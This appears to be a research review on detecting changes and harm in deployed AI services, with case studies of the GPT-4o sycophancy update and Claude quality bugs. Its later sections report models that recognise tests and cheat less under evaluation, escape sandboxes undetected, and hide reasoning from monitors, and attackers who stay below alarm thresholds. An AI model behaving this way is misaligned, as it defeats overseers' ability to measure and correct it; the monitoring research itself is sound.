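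The test also reacts to changes in settings. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added a system prompt or changed the output limit, the temperature or the format of the answer. With minor changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, but the other three models often failed under some of these changes. When the changes affected the style or format of the answers, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of the time. Yet some changes that Miao and colleagues classed as large didn't affect the results for Claude and DeepSeek, so how strongly the test reacts doesn't reliably show how large a change was.

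A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass covers only the prompts tested and doesn't certify that the reseller is honest. A dishonest reseller could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model.

### The methods compared

The yearly costs in this table are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

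| Method | Access needed | Queries per test | Cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra benchmark | Text replies | 1,000 | $332 a year | Removal of 1/16 of the weights |
| Model Equality Testing | Text replies, plus a trusted copy or earlier replies | 250 | $146 a year | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 in experiments, 24 in the field | $0.14 a year | One step of fine-tuning |
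| B3IT | Text replies at the lowest temperature | 15 | $2.20 a year | One step of fine-tuning |
| Text statistics (*You've Changed*) | Text replies | 11,000 to 22,000 | About $14 to $75 per collection | A change of about three percentage points in the share of texts from another model |
| Relay test | Text replies, plus a trusted source | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Replacement by another model, including one from the same family |

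The last column partly reflects what each team tried. Miao and colleagues, for example, did not test whether their method detects light fine-tuning.

### What an alarm means

All of these methods can show that something changed, but not that the model became less safe. The two most sensitive methods were tested on models fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, and new graphics processors or inference software could set off the same alarm. An alarm also doesn't show the direction of the change. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions between March and June 2023. A detector that compared its replies would have raised the same kind of alarm if it had become more willing.

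These tests are sensitive because they use every difference between replies, including differences unrelated to harm. An auditor could base Model Equality Testing on safety labels instead, but the test would lose power, as it does when it considers only whether answers are correct. Richter and colleagues' behavioural shift test trades sensitivity for relevance to harm by scoring only toxicity, and it is not designed to find backdoors. A test of the weights might be better at detecting backdoors, because the training that inserts one could also shift the reply to "x". None of these experiments included a backdoor, however.

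If a full audit costs $450,000, running one after every alarm would cost about $390,000 a year per endpoint at the alarm rate in the 189-endpoint study, and about $1.1 million at the higher rate in the B3IT trial. For a service that changed as often as "deepseek-chat", it would cost about $2.8 million a year, more than quarterly audits would cost. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking to decide when to investigate more closely. The next step could be a small set of safety tests, since Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report in *Test Before You Deploy* that targeted tests of particular risk areas can reveal regressions that overall scores miss.

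If a company skips its six-monthly update under the European code because it says its model has not changed, the AI Office could use these tests to check that claim. Monitoring the model's API would cost a few dollars a year, and the office could ask for an explanation whenever the replies shift.

The last audit may be out of date even if these tests detect no change. They send their own prompts and never sample what users ask, so they examine only the service. Suppose attackers find a new way past the safeguards of the illustrative service, and its violation rate doubles. Log-probability tracking would show no change, because the model still gives the same reply to "x". It would also show no change if new users asked questions that the model handles badly. The tests would miss even some changes by the developer. If the developer weakened a filter that blocks only dangerous requests, harmless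 test prompts would pass through exactly as before.

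## Do cheap signals move when harmful behaviour does?

The API tests detect that a service has changed, but an operator deciding whether to pay for an audit needs to know whether the service has become more harmful. Labels measure this directly, but only for a small share of conversations. A score from a small judge model or a refusal rate is cheap enough to collect across all conversations. Either can stand in for labels if it rises when harm rises, stays level when harm stays level, and continues to do so after the service or its users change.

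Old labelled data can show how well the proxy has tracked harm so far. Whether the proxy still tracks harm after a change depends on conversations nobody had seen when the operator chose it, so the operator has to label new conversations to check.

### What a judge's flags can prove

The illustrative service's small judge flags 500 conversations a day, of which 80 are violations and 420 are false flags, and it misses another 20 violations. On any day,

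violations = flags − false flags + missed violations

The operator sees only the flags. But if false flags never rise above 420, a day with 600 flags must contain at least 180 violations. Suppose the operator raises an alarm when this minimum exceeds 100, the normal number of violations:

| What happens | Flags | Violations | Minimum the operator infers | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 500 | 100 | 80 | No |
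| Violations double, and the judge flags all the new ones | 600 | 200 | 180 | Yes, correctly |
| New users write crime fiction, and the judge flags 100 harmless stories | 600 | 100 | 180 | Yes, falsely |
| Violations double through a phrasing that the judge misses | 500 | 200 | 80 | No |

A real rise in violations and a wave of crime fiction both produce 600 flags, so experts can tell them apart only by labelling conversations. If they label 50 randomly chosen flagged conversations, they can expect to find about 15 violations after a real rise and about 7 if the new flags are fiction. Violations that use the phrasing the judge misses are harder to find. If experts label 100 conversations a day that the judge passed, they would find about one violation a day, up from one every five days.

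Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, turned this reasoning into a formal test. It extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful change to services that get no labels after deployment:

1. Train a second model, the error estimator, to predict from an input how large the main model's error will be.
2. On labelled data from before deployment, choose a threshold for the estimate that separates large errors from small ones with few false flags.
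3. After deployment, track the share of inputs above the threshold and subtract the original share of false flags. Allow for sampling noise in a way that stays valid however often anyone checks.
4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the original share of large errors by more than a set tolerance.

Amoukou and colleagues also offer a more sensitive version, which compares the result only with the large errors that the estimator detected before deployment. In the example service, this would lower the alarm level from 100 violations to 80.

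The test limits false alarms if the share of false flags, averaged over the time since deployment, never rises above its original level. Even when this condition holds, the test can miss a rise in violations. When attackers find a phrasing the judge can't recognise, violations double but false flags stay at 420, so the condition still holds and the test raises no alarm.

The estimator can be inaccurate and still useful, because it only has to rank large errors above small ones. Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health records. They left most examples of one group out of the main model's training data, then brought that group back after deployment. Their estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Even so, the more sensitive test caught 83% of the shifts that the same test flagged as harmful when it used true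 labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Treating the estimated errors as real ones caught 67%, but 41% of its alarms were false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues used US census records to train income classifiers on data from single states in 2014, then applied them to other states and years. The test caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, although just 2% of its alarms were false. An operator could trust an alarm from such a monitor, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

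### Model uncertainty as a proxy

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) monitors image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data after deployment. Instead of a separate estimator, it uses the model's own uncertainty as the proxy, measured as 1 minus the probability of the model's top answer.

They also need a weaker condition than Amoukou and colleagues do. The equation above shows why: a missed violation makes up for a false flag. The inferred minimum is therefore correct as long as

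false flags now ≤ original false flags + violations missed now

with both sides averaged over the time since deployment. In the crime-fiction example, the left side is 520 and the right side is 440, so the condition fails.

The monitor recalculates the uncertainty threshold from the original labelled data each time the model adjusts itself. When the images had severe noise added, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on a set of satellite images where errors rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also worked when a model collapsed and began giving every image the same label, although the proxy came from the collapsed model.

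However, uncertainty failed as a proxy with methods that adjust only a classifier's last layer. These methods rescale that layer at each step, which made the uncertainty scores too similar to separate errors from correct answers, and the alarm did not go off under severe noise. Each image's distance from the nearest class was a better proxy. The condition also failed throughout the severe-noise test for a model that didn't adapt, because its threshold never changed.

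Schirmer and colleagues could see these failures because they had the true labels. They acknowledge that checking the condition for a given proxy "still requires a labeled test stream". An operator can use fewer labels by checking the proxy occasionally, but one who stops checking assumes that the relation has held through every update since the last check.

### Alarms on safety classifiers

Many operators already run safety classifiers, which estimate the probability that a prompt or reply is harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a change in these scores can serve as an alarm. Its monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that KSWIN also uses. Leong applied the monitor to four classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma.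 Each test began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks.

In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. In the remaining runs, the monitor eventually reacted to the change but also raised a false alarm, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

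This is strong evidence that the monitor detects a change in scores, but weak evidence that it detects a failing classifier. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so even a classifier that worked perfectly would have given them higher scores and set off the alarm. In one test, Leong hid harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, which cut the harmful passage entirely from 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still detected the switch to these texts, most of which were now harmless, typically within 25 to 50 prompts.

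Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed general questions with chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the share of harmless streams that set off an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, so an operator should calibrate on real traffic and recalibrate when the users change.

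The scores can also stay level while harm rises. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with endings that an automated search had designed to fool one classifier, DeBERTa. The classifier scored each prompt about as safe as an ordinary one, and the monitor on its scores failed in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard rated most of the same prompts as harmful, but the monitor on its scores still detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs. This was partly because 22 prompts is a small sample for this monitor. But a larger sample wouldn't have helped much with DeBERTa, because a successful attack moves its scores towards normal.

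A small rise in harm is difficult to detect even when the classifier recognises it. In a simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor needed harmful prompts to make up 20% of traffic before it detected them in 80% of runs. CUSUM needed only 4%, and took about 930 prompts. In the illustrative service, doubling the violation rate changes only 1% of conversations. CUSUM's advantage may not hold on real traffic. On the mixed harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate was near 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

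A monitor's scores can also stay steady because it has stopped working. Leong used reasoning models as monitors and limited the length of their output. If a model spent the whole limit on hidden reasoning, its reply was empty, and the software recorded a default score instead. At a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid scores in 100 attempts each. To give valid scores half the time, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with attack endings. With a limit between the two, o3 would score most of the harmless prompts but few of the attacks. Operators should therefore count empty replies as failures and track their number as a separate signal.

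### Safety loss after fine-tuning

Capability benchmarks are less closely linked to harm than safety classifiers are. In Richter and colleagues' experiment, even fine-tuning on mathematics made Llama 3 more toxic. A mathematics benchmark has no prompts that would elicit toxic replies, so its score can hold steady or improve while the model becomes more toxic. For the same reason, Google's first check on a new version could miss a loss of refusals.

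Fine-tuning can also weaken a proxy that worked well on the old version. Teaching Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests was meant to make it safer, but it made the frozen probes worse at monitoring the model. Leong cites a similar finding by Sahoo and colleagues. Small changes in a model's internal representations ruined the accuracy of safety classifiers that rely on them, but the classifiers' confidence stayed high, so an operator who watched only confidence would have missed the problem.

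### Whether better scores predict better outcomes

Developers also use proxies to decide whether an update can go out without a slower test. They usually check an automated judge by measuring whether it agrees with human reviewers on individual outputs. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that, for this decision, they instead need to check whether changes in the offline score predicted changes in the real outcome across past updates.

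The idea comes from clinical trials, where it is called trial-level surrogacy. A blood marker may correlate with survival across patients, but a drug that improves the marker may not help anyone live longer. Schultzberg proves that the patient-level and trial-level relations are independent, so either can hold without the other.

To measure how closely an offline score tracks the outcome, a developer needs a record of how much each past update changed both. The change in the outcome comes from an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users. The squared correlation between the true changes, R², is 1 if the score predicts the outcome perfectly and 0 if it has no linear relation to it. Noise in both measurements makes the relation look weaker. In Schultzberg's main example, a true R² of 0.6 would look like 0.24 until the developer subtracts the known noise.

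If the true changes and the measurement noise follow normal distributions, the risk of releasing an update has a simple form. For an observed score change x,

chance that the update fails to help = Φ(−m(x)/s)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, m(x) is the predicted change in the outcome, and s is the typical size of the prediction error. In Schultzberg's example, the model is a customer-support agent and the outcome is the share of tickets it resolves. In percentage points, m(x) is 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5), and s is 0.216. An update that raises the offline score by one point still has about a 33% chance of failing to help customers. To keep that risk at or below 10%, the developer can release an update without an A/B test only if the score rises by at least 2.94 points. With the same 10% limit on the risk of rejecting a good update, the developer can drop an update if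 the score falls by at least 3.02 points. Even with an R² of 0.6, which is a fairly strong relation, the other 80% of updates still need an A/B test.

The relation between a signal and harmful behaviour may hold for one kind of update and fail for another. Schultzberg simulated two kinds of update, resembling prompt changes and model replacements, with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02 respectively. Pooling them gave an R² of 0.27, which was not close to either value. A release rule fitted to the pooled data approved 10.6% of the unhelpful updates of the weaker kind, about twice the intended 5%.

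Judges can distort the relation too. In Schultzberg's example, a judge recognises 90% of good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because of a difference in style. This turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent loss of a quarter of a point. Adding more test questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of people who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but R² was only 0.023. The release threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible change is 100, so every headline had to go to an A/B test under the rule. The result shows that a precise score can be nearly useless for predicting an outcome it wasn't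 designed for, but it doesn't count against judges in general, because clarity and clicks are different goals.

### Random checks on the proxy

When a developer releases updates based on the score alone, those updates produce no outcome data, and the remaining A/B tests cover only updates with middling scores. If large score gains stop helping users, perhaps because developers have learned to optimise for the judge's score, the remaining data will reveal little of this. Schultzberg's remedy is to run A/B tests on some of the updates that the rule would release untested. These must be chosen at random so that they represent the rest.

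Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 updates in each release round. From the seventh round on, true score gains above 2 points reduced the benefit to users. Without random checks, 31% of the updates released on the score alone failed to help, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Testing a random 40% of the updates released on the score alone, and tracking the results with e-processes, detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began.

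Schultzberg calls these random tests audits, but each is an A/B test of a single update and costs far less than a safety audit. The team in the simulation would release about 19 updates per round on the score alone and test seven or eight of them, so detection would take roughly 27 tests. That number is practical for A/B tests, but 27 safety audits at $450,000 each would cost about $12 million.

Safety gates such as OpenAI's have the same problem, because models that score below the cheap tests' thresholds may get no deep dive. Suppose one in 20 cleared versions was cleared wrongly, and a developer audits four cleared versions a year at random. Each year's audits would cost $1.8 million and have about a 19% chance of including a wrongly cleared version, so the developer would need many years to estimate the error rate. Labelling a random sample of conversations is much cheaper, but it covers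 only harm that shows up in ordinary use.

Schultzberg's method also needs data from more past updates than most safety teams have. Even with 100 past updates of the same kind, the fitted rule exceeded the error rate it was meant to stay below in 20% of simulations. A developer might collect enough system-prompt changes, but is unlikely to have enough new models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

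Post-mortems record which signals staff were watching when a problem began. But companies publish them only for regressions that somebody noticed, so these reports can't show how often cheap signals fail.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, offline tests generally looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns.

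OpenAI's training methods help to explain why the proxy it trusted moved in the wrong direction. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied on such ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what the training had just optimised. A thumbs-down had usually meant that something was wrong with a reply, but training on the ratings probably weakened that relation, much as in Schultzberg's simulation. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

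After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days, much less time than in the Anthropic cases below, perhaps because the change reached all users almost at once and was easy to see in a single conversation.

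OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some volunteers try updates early. Labelling a random sample of conversations might have revealed the problem sooner, but only if the reviewers' instructions had counted harmful flattery as a violation. Reviewers checking only for dangerous instructions and forbidden content could have passed all of the flattering replies.

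### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude intermittently lowered the quality of its replies, with no reported rise in safety violations. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the company's notices for two of them. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. According to *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025), the peak mentioned earlier, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, was for the worst hour.

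User complaints were the first signal to change, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics had all failed to detect that bug, according to a summary of the post-mortem also titled *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, according to the passages that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. Those rules protect users, but an operator who relies on complaints needs a permitted way to examine the conversations behind them.

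Anthropic fixed the bugs and added tests meant to catch similar faults. A bug that affects a small share of requests barely changes an average score, even if the affected replies are much worse. If 2% of requests fail completely, a benchmark score of 80% falls only to 78.4%. Grouping results by server or type of request would help more than repeating the same benchmark more often, because the failures would stand out.

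### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes that degraded Anthropic's coding assistant in March and April 2026 produced different signals. One of them, a lower default reasoning effort, showed up in internal tests, where the assistant scored slightly lower and responded much faster. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users soon complained that the product seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change. The tests had measured the direction of the effect correctly but gave little idea of how much users would mind.

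The caching bug was harder for staff to reproduce because an experiment that ran only inside the company made their version of the product slightly different. A separate change to how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. But the bug also made the service reprocess text that it would normally have kept in its cache, which Anthropic believes explains separate reports that users were reaching their usage limits too fast. An alarm on cache failures might have given an early warning, though it would have indicated an efficiency problem and would not have measured the quality of the code.

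The system-prompt line on reply length lowered one test score by only 3%, and detecting a drop that small takes many test problems. If a model solves 70% of its test problems and an update lowers this to 67%, an ordinary comparison needs about 3,700 independent problems per version to detect the difference 80% of the time. Running both versions on the same problems reduces that number, but a benchmark with a few hundred problems could still easily miss the change.

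Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, about six weeks before the last fix on 20 April. At first, neither its tests nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. The blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026) credits one user's analysis of 6,852 session files with helping to force the inquiry, though a personal blog is weak evidence for that. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

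Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the assistant's system prompt, and tests the effect of each line separately. Changes that might make the assistant less capable will get a longer trial and a gradual release. More staff will use the same version as the public. Anthropic also reran its automated code review on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

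### Complaints as a signal of harm

In both Anthropic cases, user complaints were the most useful cheap signal, and specific examples that engineers could reproduce helped more than the total number of complaints. Complaints are a much less reliable signal of safety violations, because an attacker who gets working malware has little reason to report it, and many of the people whom GPT-4o flattered seem to have liked it. To find harms that users want or don't notice, an operator has to check conversations that nobody complained about.

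## What if the judge changes, or the model behaves differently when tested?

An operator who wants to check thousands of conversations that nobody complained about will probably use a strong judge model as the oracle. The judge often runs behind another company's API, so it can change without notice. A stricter judge may lead the operator to roll back a good update, and a more lenient one may hide a real decline. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor designed to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the service.

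### Fixed answers that test the judge

Li's monitor uses two judges. A cheap one scores every output, and a strong one scores a random sample, 30% in the main experiments. The monitor uses prediction-powered inference to combine their scores and an e-process to accumulate evidence that quality has fallen. Each combination of a topic and a quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, has its own e-process. Six topics and five qualities make 30 e-processes, so each has to reach 300 instead of 10 to raise an alarm, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 10%.

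These calculations assume that the strong judge is stable. To test this, Li sets aside an anchor set of 200 outputs that people have already scored. After every fifth output in the stream, the current judge rescores a random anchor. Additional e-processes test whether the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores has risen or fallen from its original value.

The anchor outputs and their human scores stay fixed, so changes in the service don't affect them. Only a change in the judge can move the average gap between its scores and the human scores. If people gave the anchors an average of 0.70 and the judge's average falls from 0.75 to 0.63, the judge has become stricter by 0.12.

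A stricter judge also lowers the scores in the main stream, so it can set off the alarm for the service before the anchor alarm. Li therefore adds a guard window, a number of outputs W that the operator waits before blaming the service:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | No change |
| Anchor alarm alone, or before the service alarm, or up to W outputs after it | The judge changed |
| Service alarm, with no anchor alarm up to W outputs after it | The service changed |

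With W = 300, an operator whose service alarm goes off at output 700 waits until output 1,000. At 10,000 conversations a day, that takes 43 minutes.

If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the rule wrongly reports a changed judge is at most the anchors' error budget, which Li set at 10%. This limit holds for any length of guard window. There is no such limit on wrongly reporting a changed service, because that depends on which alarm comes first. If the judge and the service both change, the rule should report a changed judge. The operator then has to recalibrate the judge before finding out whether the service got worse.

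### Two real changes to a judge

Li replayed stored scores for about 1,500 assistant answers and as many summaries of Reddit posts. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. In one test, Li replaced the strong judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most qualities. In another, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 for the answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 for the summaries.

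| What changed | Correct verdicts, answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Service only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Judge's version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge's prompt | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Judge's prompt and the service | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The perfect score for the version change is weaker evidence than it looks. The new judge was more lenient, and the main monitor responds only to falling scores, so a false alarm about the service was unlikely anyway. The result does show that the anchors can reveal a small change in the judge, which took about 100 anchor scores. Li's comparison with other detectors reports a 97% detection rate for the same change, probably because it leaves out two alarms raised before it.

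The stricter prompt tests the verdicts better because it pushed the main monitor towards a false conclusion. On the answers, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs with W = 300, but in only 91 with W = 50. In seven of the ten errors with W = 300, the service had also declined, so blaming it was partly right.

There must also be enough anchors, checked often enough, to keep up with the main monitor. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, using 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the service in 98 of 120 runs. It never did so with 200 anchors and a check every five outputs.

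Li also ran a rolling z-test on the same anchor scores, which compares the recent average gap with the original one after every new score. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams, compared with 3% for the e-processes, even though each stream contained only 240 anchor scores. A Page–Hinkley test that Li calibrated on separate unchanged streams had a false-alarm rate of 8%, but it caught the version change in only 8% of runs.

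Anchors are harder to choose when safety violations are rare. In the illustrative service, a judge that began wrongly flagging 1% of clean conversations would roughly double the reported violation rate. But there is a 37% chance that it would flag none of 100 randomly chosen clean anchors. The operator would need a much larger set, or one with many borderline cases, where a change in the judge is most likely to show.

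Anchors also can't show when an unchanged judge has become less accurate on new kinds of output. In Schultzberg's example, the judge recognised fewer good replies from the new version because their style was different. Its scores on the anchors would not change, because those are old outputs. To detect the problem, people have to label some new outputs too. Li adds that the anchor set needs fresh labels when human standards change, and that it may not detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

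### What separate monitoring by topic finds

Li's cost study used a semi-synthetic decline in quality. The answers and scores were real, but Li created the decline by filling the creative-writing stream after the change with answers that the strong judge rated unhelpful and the cheap judge rated highly. The milder version drew on a pool of 21 such answers. Costs are relative to using the strong judge on every output.

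| Share of outputs the strong judge scores | Topics | Cost | Runs that caught the mild decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, rising as evidence grows | Separate | 0.21 | 5% |
| 10%, rising as evidence grows | Separate | 0.28 | 47% |
| 20% | Separate | 0.33 | 50% |
| 30% | Separate | 0.43 | 72% |
| 10%, 20% or 30% | Pooled | 0.23 to 0.43 | 0% |
| 100% | Separate | 1.00 | 98% |

Pooling diluted the decline, and Li's monitor tolerates a fall of 0.05. If a topic makes up a sixth of traffic and its scores fall by 0.3, the overall average falls by exactly 0.05, so the monitor can't raise a valid alarm however many labels are collected. With a more severe decline, pooled monitoring at a 30% sampling rate caught 42% of cases, while separate monitoring caught 95%.

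The study's design guaranteed that the cheap judge would help little in finding the decline, so the results don't show how often a cheap judge would fail on natural changes. In a test of each combination of topic and quality, the monitor caught every decline in some combinations and none in others. It caught none in most of the combinations involving mathematics.

With the anchors, the 30% setting costs about 0.64 times as much as full strong judging. On the answers, the 300-output guard window raised this to 0.68–0.71. Li's cheap setting costs 0.21 but misses most declines. These figures exclude the cost of human labels for the anchors.

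The savings are small for the illustrative service. At Li's prices, which assume about 600 tokens of input per score, running the strong judge on all 10,000 daily conversations would cost $15.60 a day, or about $5,700 a year. The 0.64 setting would save about $2,000 a year but miss more declines. A service of this size should run the strong judge on every conversation and add anchors. At 10 million conversations a day, the same setting would save about $2 million a year, and sampling would make more sense.

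### Models that recognise tests

Even with a stable judge, fixed test prompts can give misleading results if the model recognises them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

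In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes findings by Neo Research that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can detect evaluations.

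Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests of AI agents with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. A test can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is in use.

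A constant gap between tests and real use would do little harm to change detection, because it would affect the old and new versions equally. The gap can change with an update, though. The forum user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark:

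| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Fall between versions (percentage points) | 23 | 46 |

On this task, a probe with a line saying it was a test would have shown twice the improvement of a probe without that line. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have recognised the version without the line as a test, so its cheating rate in real use could differ from both measured rates.

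Anthropic's own audits support the concern. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge examined evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader can't correct the audit results for it.

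Models are also getting harder to monitor in ways that affect labels. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, while a monitor checked their actions without access to their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so about 16% of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

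Reading a model's reasoning may help less in future. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the figure was at most about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present.

If the judge misses a larger share of violations after an update, the measured rate can leave out much of a real increase. For example, if the share it misses rises from 15% to 45% while the true violation rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises only from 0.85% to 1.1%. Li's anchors would not reveal this, because the judge is the same and only the outputs have become harder to judge.

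### Adversaries who wait or stay below the threshold

An attacker can exploit the timing of tests even if the model behaves consistently. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) studies an adversary who can interfere with an AI system, for instance by planting instructions in the data an agent reads. The adversary waits until the system has passed its assessment and nobody is checking, then acts.

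If an adversary makes a system behave safely until the assessment ends, the test results look exactly like those of a safe system, so any assessment that reliably passes safe systems will pass this one too. Singh proves that the expected extra harm afterwards grows in proportion to how long the system runs unchecked. A stricter test doesn't remove this harm if it still passes safe systems at the same rate. The proof assumes that the adversary knows when the assessment ends and keeps access to the system, and that no later evidence can revoke the pass.

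Continued monitoring limits this strategy, but an attacker may respond by keeping the harm too low to set off the alarm. In the illustrative service, an attacker who held the violation rate at 1.4%, just too low for the CUSUM to detect reliably, would cause 40 extra violations a day, or about 14,600 a year.

Singh's alternative is an e-process that bets on many possible violation rates at once and permanently stops the system when the alarm goes off. This limits the total number of violations above the accepted rate, even if the adversary can watch the evidence build up. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks allow about twice the excess. A monitor that bets on only one rate does not guarantee this.

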